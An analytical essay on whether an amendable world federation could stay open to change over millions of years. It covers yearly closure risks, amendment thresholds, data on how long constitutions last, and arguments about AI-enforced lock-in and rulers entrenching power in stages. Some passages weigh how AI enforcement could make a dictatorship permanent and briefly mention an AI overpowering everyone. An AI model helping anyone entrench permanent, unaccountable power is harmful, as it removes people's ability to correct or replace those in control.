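Suppose the world federation's founders get everything right. Voters can change the charter, including the rule for changing it. The machines that enforce the charter act on every valid vote, and no single company built them all. The federation is open to revision in its first year. To still be open in its millionth, it must avoid every vote, coup or mistake that would close it permanently. An annual risk too small to worry anyone in an ordinary country can add up to a large one over that time.

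### A fixed yearly risk

An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. Human extinction is one, and a dictatorship that could defeat all opposition forever would be another. Finnveden and his colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a society with the same chance of entering a stable state every year will probably end up in one if it lasts long enough. They call this a solid reason to expect some features of society to stabilize eventually, but they give no figure for the yearly chance.

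Let h be the yearly chance that an open order closes for good. The chance that it is still open after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk of closing | Still open after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 90% |

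If the federation had a 0.1% risk of closing to change each year, it would very likely stay open for a century, and its citizens would probably consider it safe. But it would have only a 37% chance of staying open for 1,000 years. For a 90% chance of staying open for a million years, the annual risk would have to be about one in ten million.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, gives a reason to think an open order is more likely to become locked in than a locked-in order is to reopen. Societies that oppose lock-in would keep getting new chances to change their minds, while a few years under a society that favors it might be enough to make it indefinite, so an open order lasts only if its supporters prevail every time.

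This assumes that a closed order really is permanent. Robin Hanson doubts that, since he thinks organizations and software decay even when nobody in them has to die. Suppose closed orders collapse and become open again with yearly chance r. In the long run, the world is then open for a share of the time equal to

r ÷ (h + r).

If an open world has a 0.1% chance of closing each year and a closed one has a 0.01% chance of reopening, the world is open 9% of the time, and each closed period lasts 10,000 years on average. If the chance of reopening is 1% instead, the world is open 91% of the time, and a closed period lasts about a century. So if Hanson is right about decay, the world would alternate between open and closed, but people could still spend thousands of years under an order they could not change.

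### A risk that falls

The yearly risk might also fall as people learn how to protect their institutions. Suppose the federation has a 10% chance of closing in its first decade, and the risk halves every decade after that. The chance that it stays open indefinitely is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%.

Nearly all the risk that the federation stops being open to change falls in the first 50 years. It has an 82% chance of still being open after 50 years, and its chance of staying open forever is only about half a percentage point lower.

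However, the risk has to fall fast enough. If it is 10% in the first decade, half of 10% in the second, a third of 10% in the third, and so on, the federation has a 30% chance of still being open after a million years and a 7% chance after a trillion. Given unlimited time, it will almost certainly close. In the earlier case the risks for each decade never add up to more than 20%, while here their sum grows without limit. An order has a real chance of staying open forever only if that sum is finite.

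Some risks might fall quickly. If people eventually invent nearly everything that can be invented, new weapons will stop upsetting the federation's defenses. Engineers might also find most of the faults in its enforcement machines during the first few decades. It's harder to see why the risk from ambition would halve every ten years, since every election can bring in someone who wants to end elections.

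If the risk of permanent closure kept halving, the federation would also be stable in a sense. Finnveden and his colleagues point out that if permanent closure ever became very unlikely for good, at least some minimal stabilization would already have happened. By their definition, the federation would be locked in to being open, which is a version of MacAskill's lock-in paradox. So people who want an order to stay open for a million years have to make some feature of it last that long.

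### Rulers who secure their power in stages

Rulers can reduce their own risks in the same way. In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who can be fairly sure of keeping power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure their power for another 20, and those 20 to secure it for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each period of security gives them enough time to arrange a longer one.

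After n periods, the rulers have been in power for 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years, so 17 periods cover about 1.3 million years. MacAskill doesn't say how likely they are to lose power. If the chance is 5% in each period, independently of the others, they stay in power through all 17 with probability 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. A trillion years would take 37 periods, and they would have about a 15% chance of lasting that long.

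These high figures depend on each period lasting twice as long as the one before. Rulers who faced the same 5% risk but could secure only ten more years at a time would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For the doubling to continue, the rulers' methods would have to improve enough to cut the annual risk from about 0.5% in the first period to 1 in 13 million in the seventeenth, and nobody knows whether they could.

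*AGI and Lock-in* explains why the first steps might be easy. A group doesn't have to commit the resources for permanent stability at the start, or wait until it has all the technology for it. Leaders might also take the first step without wanting to rule forever. If AI speeds up invention and politics, a single year could bring as much upheaval as several decades do now, so leaders who wanted only to live out their natural lives in safety might have to make society much more stable. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checks on AI systems, extending that stability might take few additional resources.

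Citizens might be asked to approve a series of somewhat longer terms and somewhat stronger protections, without ever voting on whether to close the order. Each time, a court could truthfully rule that voters would still be able to reverse the change. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to control the future permanently. He thinks it's likely that somebody could achieve lock-in escape velocity today.

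An open order could use the same method by spending each safe decade on protecting the next two. But if it becomes a secure dictatorship, openness is over, whereas another dictator may take over after a dictatorship falls.

### Amendments that voters can't take back

Voters might also close the order to change by mistake. A stricter amending rule lets fewer mistakes through but blocks more good changes. Suppose the federation has seven chambers that judge each amendment independently, and each approves a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3.

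| Chambers that must approve | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass | Chance that at least one of 100 bad proposals passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 97% | 13% | Almost 100% |
| Five | 85% | 2.9% | 95% |
| Six | 58% | 0.4% | 32% |
| Seven | 21% | 0.02% | 2% |

If voters can repeal an amendment, the four-chamber rule looks best. Out of 100 good and 100 bad proposals, it makes about 16 mistakes, while the six-chamber rule makes 43, nearly all of them rejections of good proposals. The mistakes under the four-chamber rule also tend to be short-lived. A proposal to repeal a bad amendment is a good proposal, so it has a 97% chance of passing the first time somebody makes it.

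If a bad amendment would be permanent, such as one that gave a ruler power no later vote could remove, whether one ever passes matters more than how many do. Under the four-chamber rule, at least one such amendment would almost certainly pass in a series of 100. The six-chamber rule is much safer, and it blocks fewer good changes than it seems to, because their supporters can try again. A good proposal has a 92% chance of passing within three attempts. Founders should therefore set a low threshold for changes that voters can undo and a high one for changes they can't.

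But opponents of openness can also try again, and any fixed threshold leaves the same risk at each attempt. If somebody makes one bad, irreversible proposal every decade, the federation has an even chance of closing within about 1,800 years under the six-chamber rule. Requiring all seven chambers extends this to about 32,000 years, which is still short compared with a million years.

A second vote would help more. If newly elected chambers had to approve the same proposal by the same six-chamber majority, a bad proposal would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of passing both votes. Norway's constitution has a similar rule, under which members must propose an amendment in one parliament and a parliament elected later decides on it.

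All these figures hold only if the chambers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that for 1% of bad proposals, a shared panic or clever propaganda persuades all seven. The chance that at least one of 100 bad proposals passes then rises to 75% under the six-chamber rule, and is still 64% if the federation requires unanimity. More chambers wouldn't help, because the new ones would be persuaded too. A long delay might help, if the panic had ended by the second vote.

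Founders also need someone to decide which proposals are irreversible, and that person will face the same pressures as anyone who interprets a constitution. Opponents of a tax reform might call it irreversible so that it has to meet the higher threshold. Ambitious rulers would present each step toward permanent power as a change that voters could always undo. The charter could instead forbid every irreversible change, as it would if voters had only continuing power, but that would also rule out settling distant stars.

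### How long constitutions have lasted

National constitutions are the closest thing to a record of how long amendable orders last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789 and estimated that they last 17 years on average. Only 19% last 50 years. According to the summary of the book that followed, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), half of all constitutions last more than 19 years. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reported that only 14 out of more than 900 had ever reached 100 years by 2014.

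Old constitutions seem to be somewhat safer than young ones. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's estimate that the yearly risk of a constitution ending peaks at 27 per 1,000 at age 15 and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. These figures are probably too low, since more than half of all constitutions would last beyond 19 years if the risk never exceeded 27 per 1,000. Even at a steady risk of 20 per 1,000, a constitution would have about a 1 in 600 million chance of lasting another thousand years.

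Constitutions that were easier to amend lasted much longer. In their 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years if its amending procedure was one standard deviation easier than average, and a 13% chance if it was one standard deviation harder. They suggest that a leader obstructed by the constitution will amend it if that is easy and discard it otherwise. Negretto, in *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, similarly argues that Latin American constitutions are likely to be replaced when politicians can't adapt them by amendment or judicial interpretation.

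Norway fits this explanation well. Scholars have counted 316 amendments to its constitution, made in 67 years after 1814. These amendments turned a constitutional monarchy into a parliamentary system, extended the vote from property holders and civil servants to all adults, and ended a ban on Jews entering the country. Amendments have had to respect the constitution's "spirit" from the beginning, so Norway combined a fixed core with changeable contents long before Germany did.

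The United States is an exception to the pattern that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. Its constitution is the oldest still in force and among the hardest to amend. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of their book, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compare it to Jeanne Calment, who was still smoking at 117 and lived to 122. Ginsburg and Melton later found, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), that a country's amendment culture predicts constitutional change better than its amending rule does. So even if founders write an easy amending rule, they may not be able to create the habit of using it.

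A constitution's lifespan also doesn't show how open it is. In 1937, Brazil's president Getúlio Vargas declared the constitution void because it would have stopped him from being re-elected. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia later got around similar limits by amendment, and their constitutions survived. By the measure Elkins and his colleagues use, flexibility saved those constitutions, but it did so by letting presidents escape limits meant to restrain them. A country can also replace its constitution without becoming less open. Sweden did so in 1974, after 165 years, and remained a democracy. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, but Elkins and his colleagues describe its government as authoritarian throughout the period when it wrote them.

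### Why this is weak evidence about a singleton

Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions were more likely to end after a defeat in war, a coup, or the adoption of a new constitution in a neighboring country. A singleton has no neighbors and can't lose a war, and loyal enforcers would protect it from a coup. Its charter might therefore last much longer than any national constitution.

The limits in a singleton's charter might not last as long as its text. Elkins and his colleagues argue that a constitution restrains leaders by making it clear when they have broken the rules, so that citizens and other politicians know when to resist together. In a singleton, that resistance might fail even if everyone joined it. A ruler could then ignore the limits without replacing the charter, which would appear durable even though its limits no longer held.

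The record is also far too short. At an average of 17 years each, 792 constitutions amount to about 13,000 years of experience. Even if none had ended, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk of ending above roughly 1 in 4,500. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years of experience without a failure. No historical record could show that an order will stay open for a million years, so anyone who believes it will has to rely on an argument about how the order works.

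Finnveden and his colleagues attribute the instability of past orders to foreign intervention, the aging and death of rulers and citizens, new technology that favored new values, and rebellion. They argue that advanced AI and a unified world could remove or greatly weaken each of these causes, so the fact that no order has ever lasted may not show that a permanent one is impossible.

### How stable an order could be

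Finnveden and his colleagues are most confident about stability over a million years on Earth, because a civilization that stagnated completely would have few occasions to change its values. They think their arguments about preserving information and defeating challengers are solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

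They are less confident about a trillion years. The civilization would have to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, and it might face physical events that nobody can predict, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old. It might also meet aliens, which they consider the most likely way for a locked-in order to end. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years. Their more cautious estimate is a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible. Neither estimate covers how likely people are to build such an order.

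Computers can keep the risk of random errors well below one in ten million a year. Suppose machines store nine copies of the charter, each with a 1% chance of being damaged in a year, and then restore all nine to match the majority. If the damage is independent, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 1 in 80 million. Storing the copies far apart keeps a single earthquake or meteor from damaging several at once.

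Karnofsky is less sure that such methods would make a whole society stable. He calls his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it. He expects technology to reduce most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their people, but is less sure that it would reduce competition between societies. Hanson had earlier criticized him on this point, arguing that military and economic rivalry could keep the world changing. Karnofsky replies that rivalry might also end. The first society to develop advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, or the major powers could divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack one another.

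In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that immortality is far from enough to produce either stable values or a takeover of the world, because people change their values within one lifetime and immortal beings can compete with each other. He also doubts that a single AI could improve fast enough to overpower everyone else. Even if one power came to dominate Earth's civilization, he expects it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he says the question isn't about "forever". This last objection is stronger against a trillion-year order than a million-year one, which could end long before the aliens arrived.

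If Finnveden and his colleagues are right, their methods could also protect an open order. They list democratic control of civilization's future decisions among the goals an institution could preserve. Machines might keep that goal intact for a million years and defeat anyone who tried to stop the voting, but they could not make voters' mistakes as rare as errors in the nine copies. Voters talk to one another, as they should, so they may all be wrong at once. If the charter lets them make irreversible changes, a single shared mistake could permanently close the order to revision.
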